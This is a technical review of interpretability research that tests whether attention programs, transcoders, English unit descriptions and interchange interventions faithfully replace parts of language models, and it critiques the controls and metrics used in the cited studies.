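Since every row sums to 1, the IoU equals $s/(2-s)$, where $s$ is the average share of attention that the program puts in the right place. An IoU of 75% means about 86% of the attention is in the right place.

The mean IoU was 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama-1.1B and 79% for Llama-3B. An appendix gives lower figures for GPT-2 (61%) and TinyLlama (67%). A substantial fraction of heads scored below 60%. The programs fitted BERT worst, perhaps because its heads can attend in both directions.

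A program can have a high IoU and still miss the part of the pattern that matters. Suppose a head puts 90% of its attention on the first token of every text and 10% on whichever earlier word is relevant. A program that always attends to the first token scores 82%, but it misses the 10% that depends on the text.

Hayes and colleagues replaced a head's matrix with the program's and kept the head's value vectors and output matrix. They replaced heads in order of IoU, starting with the best match. Replacing 25% of the heads raised perplexity by an average of 16% (about 0.15 nats) across the three models. This is a best case, because the programs fit these heads best and the text came from TinyStories. Replacing heads with a lower IoU generally did more damage.

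On six question-answering benchmarks, the models kept their accuracy with up to 30–40% of their heads replaced. Hayes and colleagues conclude that the programs can almost completely capture what these heads do. But each benchmark had only 200 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, and a drop of a few points on any one benchmark could easily go unnoticed. The conclusion also depends on how well the same models perform when the heads are replaced with the wrong programs or removed.

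### Wrong programs and missing heads

As one control, Hayes and colleagues replaced each head with a random program from a different category than its best match. Perplexity rose by more than 1,000% by the time 5–10% of heads had been replaced, an increase of at least 2.4 nats in cross-entropy loss. With 25% replaced, Llama-3B scored close to chance, with 48% on PIQA, which has two options per question, and 26% on ARC-Easy, which usually has four.

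The attention patterns of these heads therefore can't be arbitrary. But a wrong program can do much more harm than removing the head. It makes the head attend to the wrong tokens, and the head then writes their value vectors into the residual stream at full strength. This is spoofing in Li and Janson's sense. A program can do far better than a wrong one merely by keeping the head's output small.

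In all three models, the average patterns of different categories also overlapped by more than the 40% limit that Hayes and colleagues had set. Some supposedly wrong programs may therefore have been partly right, which would make this control milder than intended.

The more informative control deletes the same heads in the same order. In TinyLlama, deleting the first quarter of the heads did as little harm as replacing them with programs. On question answering, deletion and replacement gave nearly the same results until about a third of TinyLlama's heads, or about half of GPT-2's, were affected. The 30–40% of heads that the models could apparently do without falls within this range for GPT-2 and mostly within it for TinyLlama, so unchanged accuracy is weak evidence that the programs for those heads are right.

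The better evidence for the programs comes from replacing more than a few heads. In those tests, models with programs answered more questions correctly than models with the same heads deleted. Hayes and colleagues interpret the results similarly, describing programs and deletion as interchangeable for the heads that are easiest to remove. They suggest that any improvement from replacing a few heads may resemble the benefit of pruning.

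### Heads that can be removed without harm

The attention heads that are easiest to describe may often be the ones whose removal affects the model least. Softmax forces a head's attention weights to sum to 1 even when no token is relevant, and many heads then put most of their attention on the first token, a pattern known as an attention sink. The first token's value vector is often close to zero, in which case the head's output is also close to zero. A program that always attends to the first token will match such a head closely, but swapping it in will have nearly the same effect as deleting the head.

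In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how common inactive heads are in 14 models. They tried 12 ways of identifying inactive heads, selected heads separately for each input, and set the selected heads' outputs to zero. On average, they could zero more than 12% of the heads while keeping accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, within 1% of the original. In Llama-3.2-3B, which Hayes and colleagues also used, they could zero about 8%. These are lower bounds, since a better selection method might find more inactive heads.

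First-token attention was a poor guide to which heads were inactive. Selecting heads by this measure alone found fewer than 5% on average. The size of a head's output was usually more reliable, because a head can attend to many tokens and still write very little if their value vectors are small. Deleting a head is therefore a better way to test whether it matters than looking at its attention pattern.

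The choice of test also matters. In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) permanently removed the heads that attended most to the first token. They then measured average accuracy on eight multiple-choice benchmarks and perplexity on Wikipedia text.

| Model | Pruning ratio | Accuracy before and after | Perplexity before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 12.5% | 64.8%, 64.1% | 10.2, 11.3 |
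| Qwen3-4B | 12.5% | 64.9%, 64.3% | 17.3, 19.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25% | 71.6%, 69.4% | 10.2, 13.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 67.3%, 63.1% | 7.7, 20.6 |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions can fall only slightly even when a model is considerably damaged. In Qwen3-4B, accuracy fell by 0.6 percentage points while perplexity rose by 15%. In Llama-3.1-8B, it fell by 4.2 points while perplexity more than doubled. The question-answering results of Hayes and colleagues are therefore weaker evidence than their perplexity results, even though the questions came from outside the story collection.

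### A fixed pattern as the baseline

A program may work better than deleting the head and still misdescribe how the head's attention depends on the words in the text. Many heads have a typical pattern, such as attending to nearby tokens, and a program that reproduces it could keep much of the head's effect while ignoring the text. Replacing each head's pattern with its own average over many inputs would provide a baseline for this, but neither of Hayes and colleagues' controls does so.

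Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, replaced heads' attention patterns with each head's average pattern in six BERT-type models. The models lost little or no performance on six language tasks when half of their heads were replaced this way. When all of them were, performance fell by a mean of 8%, and the better models tended to lose more.

Their results for RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, show how much better a fixed pattern can work than deletion. The scores below are for a smaller version of RoBERTa with all its attention patterns replaced.

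| Task | Original | Average patterns | All heads deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names in text | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| Judging whether sentences are acceptable | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.09 |

On the name task, patterns that ignore the text recovered 91% of the performance lost to deletion, compared with 58% on acceptability. A program might therefore recover 90% of the loss on one task without containing any correct rule about words. Hassid and colleagues trained a new classifier on top of each altered model, which may have compensated for some of the damage, so patterns that ignore the text could recover less in an ordinary replacement test. They would still be a useful baseline, since a program based on the claim that a head responds to particular words should outperform them.

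### Why another head's program usually fits better

In TinyLlama, as in GPT-2, almost every head (99.9%) matched best with a program written for a different head. The program written for a head had a mean IoU of 46% in GPT-2 and 28% in TinyLlama, compared with 61% and 67% for the best-matching program in the library for each head.

The best program for a head is rarely one written from that head's own examples, largely because the library is so large. Hundreds of programs compete for each head, and only one or a few came from its own examples. If all the programs in a library of 1,000 were equally likely to win, a head's own program would lose 99.9% of the time. The TinyLlama result is therefore about what chance would produce, though a program could be well above average for its head and still not be the best of 1,000. In GPT-2, a head's own program won for six of 144 heads (about 4%), which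 is better than chance.

Heads also resemble each other. If fifty heads mostly attend to the first token, one simple program for that pattern will fit all fifty, and it may fit them better than a more elaborate program that a language model wrote after seeing a few sentences. In Llama-3B, a small set of programs best matched most heads. Hayes and colleagues caution that heads sharing a program still differ substantially. For example, some attend mainly to the first token but occasionally do something else.

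A head's main function may lie in its occasional departures from its usual pattern. A program shared by a group of heads is good evidence of what they have in common, but it can miss what distinguishes one head from the others. To check for this, a tester could score the program separately on the tokens where the head departs from its usual pattern, and repeat the deletion control on those tokens.

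### Rules for what a head writes

The programs leave out half of what a head does. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) tried to write rules that connect the two halves. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of every head in GPT-2 Small, then looked for combinations of earlier features that activate each autoencoder unit.

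A simple rule might activate a unit for "English" when a Canadian city is followed later by "speaks". An absence rule adds an exception, such as suppressing the unit when the city is Montreal. Counting rules depend on which of two patterns occurs more often. About 100 simple rules were enough to describe most of the units well, but absence rules affected more than a quarter even in the first layer. Researchers can easily miss absence rules if they look only at texts that activate a unit, because the exceptions leave it inactive.

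Friedman and colleagues checked whether their rules could distinguish the 100 passages that activated a unit most from 100 random passages that didn't activate it at all. They did not put the rules into the network, which would have been a harder test because a substitute for the head also has to predict how active the unit is, including on the many passages that activate it weakly. Even on the easier test, the rules for later layers did worse and needed more terms.

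### Models that convert into programs

Another approach is to train a network whose parts are already close to lines of code. *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023) introduced a modified transformer that can be converted automatically into a readable program after training. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) developed the idea for arithmetic. In its Discrete Transformer, each variable is a single number, and training gradually forces every attention head to copy one number from one position. Small networks, usually with two inputs each, do the calculations. A search program then finds a formula for each network.

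For example, a model trained to say whether the current and previous bits differ yielded the formula

$$y_t = x_t + x_{t-1} - 2x_t x_{t-1}$$

which gives the right answer for every pair of bits. The extracted programs reached 100% accuracy on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers, but only 2% on one about motion in a magnetic field. The restrictions that make these networks easy to convert also limit what they can compute, and a program extracted from one of them is not evidence about the heads of GPT-2.

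Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, came closer to testing ordinary models. They trained small GPT-2-style networks on simple tasks and rewrote each whole network in a version of RASP, a programming language designed to describe transformers. They then deleted and simplified lines as long as the program still matched the network. A direct translation of one four-layer network, which found the most frequent character in a string, would have taken about 16 million lines, but the simplified program needed only three. The program for a network that copied strings used the same mechanism as an induction head.

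Huang, Bakalova and colleagues counted a program as successful if it made the same predictions as the network, at every position scored in training, on at least 90% of inputs. They found such programs for all eight algorithmic tasks where the network could handle longer inputs than it had trained on, and for none of the three where it couldn't. For formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules, they succeeded on nine of the 14 where the network generalised to longer strings and on none of the other three. They think the networks that failed to generalise probably contain no short program. That would not explain the five languages where the network generalised but the method failed. They acknowledge that the method can miss a short program if the network violates the method's simplifying assumptions.

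## Replacing feed-forward layers with sparse networks and written descriptions

Feed-forward layers are harder to describe in words than attention heads. A head's attention pattern at least shows which tokens it uses, while a feed-forward layer turns one vector into another through thousands of neurons, many of which respond to several unrelated things. Researchers have therefore mostly replaced these layers with networks trained to imitate them rather than with written rules.

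### How a transcoder works

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, explored the most common kind of imitation, the transcoder. For a layer input $h$ it computes

$$z = \phi(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad T(h) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

A unit's row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ determines which inputs activate it, and its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the vector it adds to the output when active. The function $\phi$ sets most activations to zero, either by removing those below a threshold or by keeping only the $k$ largest (TopK).

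To train a transcoder, researchers run the original model on a large body of text and record the layer's input and output at every token. They then adjust the transcoder's weights, but never the model's, to reduce

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert m(h) - T(h)\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i \lVert d_i\rVert\, z_i\right]$$

where $d_i$ is the column of unit $i$ and $\lambda$ sets how heavily to penalise activity. The factor $\lVert d_i\rVert$ stops the transcoder from avoiding the penalty by shrinking its activations and lengthening its columns. With TopK the penalty is unnecessary. For a replacement test, the tester intercepts the layer's output and writes $T(h)$ to the residual stream instead of $m(h)$.

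A sparse autoencoder trained on the layer's activations would also give sparse units, but each would typically be a combination of a great many neurons, and every neuron has its own nonlinear function. This makes it hard to say how one unit affects another. With transcoders, leaving aside attention and rescaling steps, the direct effect of unit $i$ on a unit $j$ in a later layer is

$$z_i\,(e_j \cdot d_i)$$

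where $e_j$ is unit $j$'s row of its encoder. Only $z_i$ depends on the text. The other factor is a fixed weight that a researcher can read off once. On models with 120 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters, Dunefsky and colleagues found transcoders at least on par with sparse autoencoders in sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability.

### Reconstruction and replacement

A transcoder normally trains to match the layer's output, whereas a replacement test asks whether the model still makes the same predictions. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, call these reconstruction and replacement, and found that the better substitute by one measure can be the worse by the other. They measured replacement by KL divergence and reconstruction by the fraction of variance unexplained:

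$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert m(h) - T(h)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert m(h) - \bar m\rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar m$ is the layer's average output, so a substitute that always returns the average scores 1 and a perfect one scores 0.

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared transcoders with a substitute made from the layer's own neurons. At each token, the substitute keeps only the 32 to 128 neurons with the largest activations, depending on the setting, and sets the rest to zero. In Gemma 3 4B, which has 10,240 neurons per layer, the uncorrected substitute had a high KL divergence and an FVU above 1, which is worse than predicting a constant. They then trained a linear map for each layer to correct the pruned output. This brought the KL divergence below that of the transcoders, but the FVU remained substantially higher than the transcoders'. Adding more trained terms lowered the FVU but barely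 changed the KL divergence. They found the same pattern in other models.

They conclude that some of what transcoders learn to reproduce doesn't affect the model's behaviour. That fits the second-order expansion, in which the effect of an error depends on its direction as well as its size. But the comparison wasn't quite even. The linear maps were trained partly on KL divergence, the measure on which they then did better, and each map has about 6.6 million fitted parameters in Gemma 3 4B. Transcoders given the same extra training might have caught up.

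### Transcoder units that copy neurons

Many transcoder units largely copy single neurons in the layer the transcoder imitates. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared every unit in 13 published transcoders with the neurons of the layer it imitates. They call a unit a neuron feature if its encoder row and decoder column both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with the corresponding weights of the same neuron. Two-thirds of the way through Gemma 3 27B, neuron features made up 37% of the units and accounted for 83% of all unit activations.

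The share of activations that are copies depends on the model and the threshold. At the same relative depth, it ranged from 38% to 83% across the transcoders. With the stricter threshold, averaged over the second half of each model, it ranged from 14% to 59%. Copies were usually rarer in early layers.

The copies also seem to account for most of what the transcoder gets right about the layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski computed the layer's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that describes how its output responds to small changes in its input, and compared it with the transcoder's. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the two matrices was about 0.3. It was still about 0.3 when they used only the copies, but about 0.05 when they used only the other units. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the contributions of a set of copies important for arithmetic reduced accuracy on addition from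 94.3% to 30.6%.

Another check is to train a transcoder twice with different random seeds, since a unit that reflects something in the layer should appear both times. With 32,000 units and TopK, about 9,800 units had a close counterpart in the other run, and 7,600 of those were copies. With a million units, only 22,000 had a counterpart. However, a transcoder with 262,000 units that used learned thresholds instead of TopK had 67,000 units with a counterpart, of which at most 13,000 could be copies. Shabalin and Piotrowski do not explain the rest, which weaken their broader claim that only the copies correspond reliably to something in the layer.

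Transcoder units that don't copy the layer's own neurons are often readable. For 75.6% of 1,500 common two-word phrases, such as "social security", the transcoder unit that best detected the phrase also had that phrase in the passage that activated it most. The figure for neurons was close to zero. It remains uncertain whether the model itself uses units like these. When a transcoder passes a replacement test, the units that copy neurons may account for much of its success, so it would help to ablate the copies and the other units separately and report both results.

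### Replacing every layer at once

Ameisen and colleagues used a variant called a cross-layer transcoder. Each unit reads from the residual stream at one layer but can write to the output of that layer and every later one. The imitation of layer $\ell$'s output is therefore a sum over all layers up to $\ell$:

$$\hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, z^{\ell'}$$

All the layers train together, to minimise their total squared error plus a penalty on activity.

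Cross-layer transcoders are meant to shorten explanations. On a prompt that asks for Copenhagen's country by analogy with Zagreb and Croatia, separate transcoders for each layer produced a seven-step chain consisting only of units for Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder replaced this chain with units in the first layer. In one pair of graphs for the same prompt, the average path from input to output was 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with the cross-layer one.

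But a shorter path can omit part of the model's actual computation. In the same example, the per-layer transcoders showed Copenhagen units activating a Denmark unit, after which the two groups reinforced each other. The cross-layer transcoder does not show this interaction. If the original model does work this way, the cross-layer transcoder produces the right output by a different mechanism from the model's. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this risk.

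The full replacement model substitutes the transcoder for all the feed-forward layers. The attention heads run as usual, but they receive the altered residual stream, and errors from earlier layers feed into later ones. The best version for the 18-layer model had 10 million units, an average of 88 of which were active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. Despite this close match to the layers' outputs, its top prediction agreed with the original model's on only 50% of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues had excluded trivial predictions by keeping only prompts where the original model was right but gave its answer a probability below 80%, so agreement on ordinary text was probably higher.

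Image models show a similar gap. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) tested a 12-layer version of CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing it with written labels. The model cuts each image into patches and uses one token per patch, plus a summary token whose final vector represents the whole image. Their transcoders explained about 90% of the variance in the layers' outputs. The table shows accuracy on two sets of images after different swaps.

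| Feed-forward outputs replaced | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.65% | 80.42% |
| Last two layers, all tokens | 61.20% | 80.58% |
| All layers, summary token only | 61.74% | 80.86% |
| All layers, all tokens | 51.12% | 68.90% |

Chatzoudis and colleagues describe the summary-token substitutes as reliable. But when only the summary token's outputs are replaced, every patch token still goes through the original layers, and the summary token can draw on their results through attention. The missing comparison is how much accuracy would remain if the summary token's feed-forward outputs were simply removed. With everything replaced, ordinary per-layer transcoders scored 53.89% and 70.10%, slightly better than cross-layer ones, whereas Ameisen and colleagues found the cross-layer version better for language.

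*DifFRACT* also replaced all 32 feed-forward layers of the image generator FLUX.1[schnell] without the error terms that correct the substitutes for each prompt. On the example prompts, the new images kept the composition, object placement and style of the originals, but differed in textures, small objects and sharp edges. Whether a swap in an image generator counts as changing the output therefore depends on the level of detail compared.

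### Exact agreement on one prompt

Ameisen and colleagues study individual prompts with a local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt and store its attention patterns, its normalisation factors and the transcoder's error at every layer and token. The local model reuses the stored patterns and factors and adds the stored errors to the transcoder's outputs. It reproduces the original's output exactly on that prompt, and would do so with any transcoder.

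The exact match makes influence easier to trace, but it is not a test result. With attention and normalisation fixed, the input to each unit is a sum of contributions from earlier units, tokens and error terms. Researchers can draw these contributions as a network of arrows, called an attribution graph, and follow them from the prompt to the answer.

A more telling measure is how much of the influence in the graph comes from the error terms, which have no explanation. Ameisen and colleagues' replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens through the transcoder's units. In one graph they present as representative, the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.61 and the per-layer transcoders 0.37. About 39% of the influence in the cross-layer version therefore came from errors, even though the output matched perfectly.

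Freezing attention also leaves out why a head attends to a particular token, because the stored pattern fixes that in advance. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later says "Aunt" again, an induction head will lead the model to predict "Sally". The graph shows that the prediction came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the head attended there. Ameisen and colleagues say that cases like this can make their graphs essentially useless.

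### High agreement on narrow prompts

In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report much higher agreement than 50%. They used per-layer transcoders with 163,840 units in each layer to study language models that store facts about a user and retrieve them in later conversations. The replacement model's top prediction matched the original's 98.7% of the time for the Qwen-3 models with 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, and 97.3% of the time for those with 4 and 8 billion. The KL divergence, computed over the 100 highest logits, was below 0.003 nats in every case.

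These results are compatible with the 50% because the prompts were so different. Mao and colleagues used 50 prompts for each of three operations: extracting a fact, deciding what to do with it, and answering from memory. With 150 prompts per model, 98.7% agreement means two disagreements and 97.3% means four. Every prompt ended with the opening of a structured answer, and the test covered only the next token. For the decision about a stored fact, the instructions allowed only four answers: add, update, delete or none. Ameisen and colleagues used varied text and deliberately removed the confident predictions.

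It is also unclear how much the models needed their feed-forward layers to answer these prompts. If they gave the same answers with those layers ablated, 98.7% agreement would be weak evidence that the transcoders are accurate. Agreement would also have been easier to reach if attention was frozen at the original model's values, as it was when Mao and colleagues traced circuits. They used the figure to try to rule out a poor transcoder as the reason they found no sign of the circuits that extract and retrieve facts in the smallest model. Narrow prompts are appropriate for that purpose because the circuits were missing on those same prompts, but the figure can't show that the transcoders reproduce Qwen-3's feed-forward layers in general.

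### Imitating only what fine-tuning changed

Another way to get a closer match is to imitate less. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, compared a mathematical language model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with a version of it that had trained further on long written-out reasoning. They kept the earlier model's feed-forward layers and trained a transcoder at each layer to supply only the difference:

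$$m_{\text{base}}(h) + T(h) \approx m_{\text{reasoning}}(h)$$

Everything else in the network came from the reasoning model. Each of the 28 transcoders had 8,192 units. Depending on the version, an average of 0.1 to 10 units per layer were active at each token, compared with 20 to 200 for typical transcoders that imitate a whole layer.

Hu and colleagues trained the transcoders to work as replacements as well as to reconstruct layer outputs. The training objective included the KL divergence from the reasoning model's outputs and a "bridging loss". To compute the bridging loss, they ran one model up to a given layer, fed the result into the remaining layers of the other, and penalised any divergence in the final predictions. They did this at every layer and in both directions. This is meant to stop the transcoders from relying on each other's mistakes. When all of them train together on the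 final output, a later transcoder can learn to cancel an earlier one's error, and the model then predicts well even though neither transcoder is a good substitute for its layer.

Without the bridging loss, the internal states still matched the original's closely, but the KL divergence rose substantially when Hu and colleagues replaced only some of the layers. With the loss included, replacing some of the layers always did less damage than replacing all of them, as one would expect if each transcoder were a fair substitute for its own layer.

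They measured how often each model's top prediction differed from the reasoning model's, over 5 million tokens.

| Model | Top prediction differs |
|---|---|
| Original mathematical model | 39.2% |
| Reasoning model with the earlier feed-forward layers | 28.5% |
| The same, plus transcoders with 0.1 active units | 13.6% |
| The same, plus transcoders with 10 active units | 9.2% |
| Earlier feed-forward layers, retrained without a sparsity limit | 8.5% |

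The second row is the right baseline because that model lacks exactly the change the transcoders are supposed to supply. The best transcoders eliminated about two-thirds of that model's disagreements. The last row roughly estimates the best result achievable with the transcoders' training data, which came from a different reasoning model. On tests of mathematics and science, the transcoders typically recovered 50–90% of the accuracy reasoning training had added. They also reproduced the long answers, which ran to about 13,000 tokens on the hardest mathematics test.

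The agreement of about 91% here isn't comparable with the 50% for the 18-layer model, because most of the feed-forward computation still happens in a trained layer that nobody has explained. The result supports a claim about what reasoning training changed in these layers, which is narrower than a claim about what the layers do.

### Rewriting a layer in English

All these substitutes still need someone to describe their units. Paulo and Belrose tested whether the descriptions could do the work themselves. They chose the sixth feed-forward layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, and trained a transcoder with 32,768 units, of which 32 could be active at each token:

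$$T(h) = W_2\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_1 h + b_1) + W_{\text{skip}}\,h + b_2$$

The term $W_{\text{skip}}\,h$ is a direct linear path from input to output. In experiments, adding it made the transcoder match the original layer more closely without making its units harder to interpret.

Paulo and Belrose compare the losses with those of earlier checkpoints, which are copies of Pythia saved during training. Replacing one layer of this small model with the transcoder alone, without any English descriptions, raised the loss to that of a checkpoint that had seen only 25% of the training data. They expected that rewriting every layer would make the model unusable.

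Next, a language model read passages that activated each unit and described the unit in one sentence. A second model, Llama 3 8B, received a description and a new passage, and rated how strongly the unit should respond to the last token. Paulo and Belrose averaged the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the model gave it. They did this for every unit on 10,000 passages, for a total of about 327 million predictions.

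Quantile normalisation then corrected the scale of the ratings. For each unit, a rating $s$ becomes

$$\tilde s = F_{\text{real}}^{-1}\big(F_{\text{pred}}(s)\big)$$

where $F_{\text{pred}}$ gives the proportion of ratings at or below $s$, and $F_{\text{real}}^{-1}$ finds the real activation at the same position in its own distribution. If a unit is really active on one token in a thousand, only the top thousandth of its ratings stay above zero. The order of the ratings doesn't change. Finally, they kept the 32 largest predictions for each token and passed them through the trained output vectors.

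With every unit simulated, the loss was that of a checkpoint trained on 10–15% of the data. Replacing the layer's output with zeros gave about the same loss. Simulating only a random fraction of the units gave a higher loss than using zeros, while simulating only the units with the best-scoring descriptions gave a slightly lower one. Without normalisation, the model performed as though it had barely trained, and simulating even 20% of the units seriously hurt performance. A similar experiment with a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream gave similar results.

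Zero was, if anything, a lenient baseline. Against optimal ablation, the descriptions would probably have looked worse.

### Why 99% is not enough

Paulo and Belrose blame low specificity. Specificity is the proportion of inactive units that the simulator correctly predicts to be inactive. At each token, 32 units are active and 32,736 are not. A simulator with 99% specificity would therefore activate about 327 units by mistake, or about ten for each unit that is really active. The table repeats the calculation for other levels of specificity, assuming that the simulator also finds all 32 active units.

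| Specificity | False activations per token | Share of predicted activations that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | about 6,500 | 0.5% |
| 99% | about 330 | 9% |
| 99.9% | about 33 | 49% |
| 99.99% | about 3 | 91% |

The measured specificity was around 80%. When there are a thousand inactive units for each active one, even a description that sounds accurate would wrongly mark about 200 units as active for every unit that really is, which is too many for the descriptions to be usable.

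Quantile normalisation removes most of the false activations by making each unit activate only as often as it really does. But it keeps only the highest ratings, so it discards real activations that the simulator rated lower. Keeping the top 32 has the same weakness, since there is little reason to expect those to be the right ones.

The normalisation also used little data. An average unit is active on 32 of 32,768 tokens, or about one in a thousand, so it is active in about ten of the 10,000 passages. Fitting the upper end of a distribution from ten examples is unreliable, and with only 1,000 passages the results were much worse. When Paulo and Belrose instead matched the ratings to the real activations on the test passages, the rewritten model beat the zero baseline. That improvement is hard to credit to the descriptions, because the normalisation then used information from the test data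 about how often each unit was active. Paulo and Belrose expect that 100,000 passages would have given a similar improvement, but they couldn't afford to run them.

The simulator may also be partly responsible for the failure, since an 8-billion-parameter model can misapply a good description. But there is some evidence that the descriptions contribute too, since those that scored higher on a separate test of whether they could identify activating passages also had higher specificity and found more of the real activations. A description written only from passages that activate a unit lacks information about near misses. Paulo and Belrose suggest using pairs of very similar units to bring out the details that distinguish them.

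A newer method describes a whole activation vector instead of one unit at a time. In Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, one adapted copy of a model turns an activation into a few fragments of English, and another turns the English back into an activation. The rebuilt activations capture about 60–80% of the variance. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that this shows only that the text contains enough information to identify the activation. The text could do that and still be wrong about what the activation does. Variance explained also measures only reconstruction, so it doesn't by itself show whether the model would behave normally with the rebuilt activation in place.

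### Does the explanation apply to the original model?

Šekrst and Geld raise a more general objection to trained substitutes. An explanation found in a replacement model describes that model, and it applies to the original only if the two work in the same way. Matching outputs can't establish this, because two different mechanisms can produce the same outputs on every test. Šekrst and Geld compare this to biology, where researchers study a convenient organism and draw conclusions about another.

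Ladner and Althoff make a similar complaint, using the example of a safety check that relies on a substitute's active units. The check blocks a request about culturing a pathogen but lets a paraphrase through because the units now indicate workplace culture. They propose proving an upper limit on how far the substitute's output can be from the layer's, in any coordinate, over a region of inputs around a sentence. For GPT-2, they found that the gap was generally larger for transcoders than for sparse autoencoders and grew in later layers. Such a limit is stronger than an average over test prompts, but it still concerns only reconstruction, and a small gap in the output doesn't prove that the substitute's units correspond to anything in the original layer.

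An explanation taken from a substitute makes predictions that researchers can test on the original model. Šekrst and Geld describe a well-known case from work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which the model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. In the attribution graph, a unit for Texas became active before the answer "Austin". If the original model goes through an intermediate step about Texas, changing that step should change the answer. The researchers suppressed the Texas unit's contribution in the original model and added one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the substitute had misrepresented the computation, the original model would probably not have given the predicted answer.

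Ameisen and colleagues checked such predictions more systematically. For pairs of units, they compared the influence shown in the graph with how much ablating the first unit changed the second in the original model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. They also made the same perturbations in the local replacement model and the original. One layer later, the resulting changes pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4, and the differences grew over the following layers. The graphs are therefore a good source of hypotheses, but a particular chain of several steps needs its own experiment.

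Šekrst and Geld accept that interventions reduce the problem, but not that they remove it. The experimenter still chooses the intervention from the transcoder's units. Adding a vector for California might change the answer even if the model doesn't normally reach "Austin" through a separate representation of Texas.

Hu and colleagues traced words that signal hesitation, such as "wait", in the reasoning model's answers to about 5,600 transcoder units, or 2.4% of the total. Removing those units from the substitute shortened its answers by more than half and didn't reduce accuracy on three of four tests. Suppressing the same units' directions in the original reasoning model also shortened its answers, as the explanation predicted, but accuracy fell slightly.

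## Swapping in activations that the claim treats as equivalent

The English descriptions that Paulo and Belrose tested had to be converted into numbers to go into the network, and errors in that conversion may have hidden what the descriptions got right. A tester can avoid the conversion by substituting the module's own activation from another input that has the same value of the claimed feature. The tester still has to say which inputs are equivalent, but doesn't have to write code that imitates the module.

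### Interchange interventions

The Stanford AI Lab illustrates the basic experiment with a small network that adds three numbers. The claim is that one of its internal states, L3, holds the sum of the first two numbers. The experimenter runs the network on 1, 3, 5, which gives 9, and on 4, 5, 6, which gives 15. The experimenter then copies L3 from the second run into the first. If the claim is right, the network now adds 4 + 5 from the second input to the final 5 from the first, and outputs 14.

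Researchers call this exchange an interchange intervention. It is a form of activation patching in which they predict the exact output by making the same exchange in a high-level model, a short program with a variable for each claimed intermediate value. Other accounts of L3 imply different outputs. If L3 held only the second number, the network would output 1 + 5 + 5 = 11, and if the network didn't use L3 at all, it would still output 9.

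Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of exchanges after which the network gives the predicted output. With $b$ for the input that receives the activation and $s$ for the input that supplies it, the accuracy is

$$\Pr_{b,\,s}\big[\,D(m(u(s)),\,b) = h(X(s),\,b)\,\big]$$

where $X(s)$ is the value of the program's variable on $s$, and $h$ computes the program's output from that value and $b$. If the inputs are random digits, a state that the network never uses would score 6.7%, because the prediction comes true only when the first two digits of both inputs have the same sum. A state that held only the second number would score 10%. A network can answer every ordinary input correctly and still score below 100%, if it reaches its answers by a different route from the program's.

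Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, set out the theory behind such experiments. They treat the network and the program as causal models, which are sets of variables with a rule for computing each one. An intervention overrides some of the rules. In the simplest case, each variable of the program has its own group of variables in the network, and a function translates the group's values into the program's terms. Write $\mathcal{N}_i$ for all the network's values under an intervention $i$, $\tau$ for the translation, and $\omega(i)$ for the matching intervention on the program $\mathcal{H}$. The program is a causal abstraction of the network if

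$$\tau(\mathcal{N}_i) = \mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}$$

for every permitted intervention. In other words, changing the network and translating the result gives the same values as translating the change and making it in the program.

Interchange accuracy is a weaker check because it compares only the outputs. Suppose the program computes a variable that never affects its answer. The tester could match this variable with any unused state in the network, and the accuracy would stay perfect whatever that state encodes. A low score can also be misleading, because there are a huge number of ways to match a large network's states with a program's variables. The program may be right, and the tester may have matched its variables with the wrong states.

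In a replacement test, the two inputs share the value of the claimed feature, so the output should not change. But swapping a state that the network never uses doesn't change the output either, so a false claim that this state holds the sum would pass. Interchange between inputs with different sums would show that the claim is false, because the output would stay at 9 when it should become 14. Causal scrubbing can show this too, because it also scrambles every part of the network that the claim leaves out.

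### Causal scrubbing step by step

*Causal scrubbing* (Redwood Research, 2022) turns a claim about a whole mechanism into a list of permitted swaps, then performs as many of them as possible at once.

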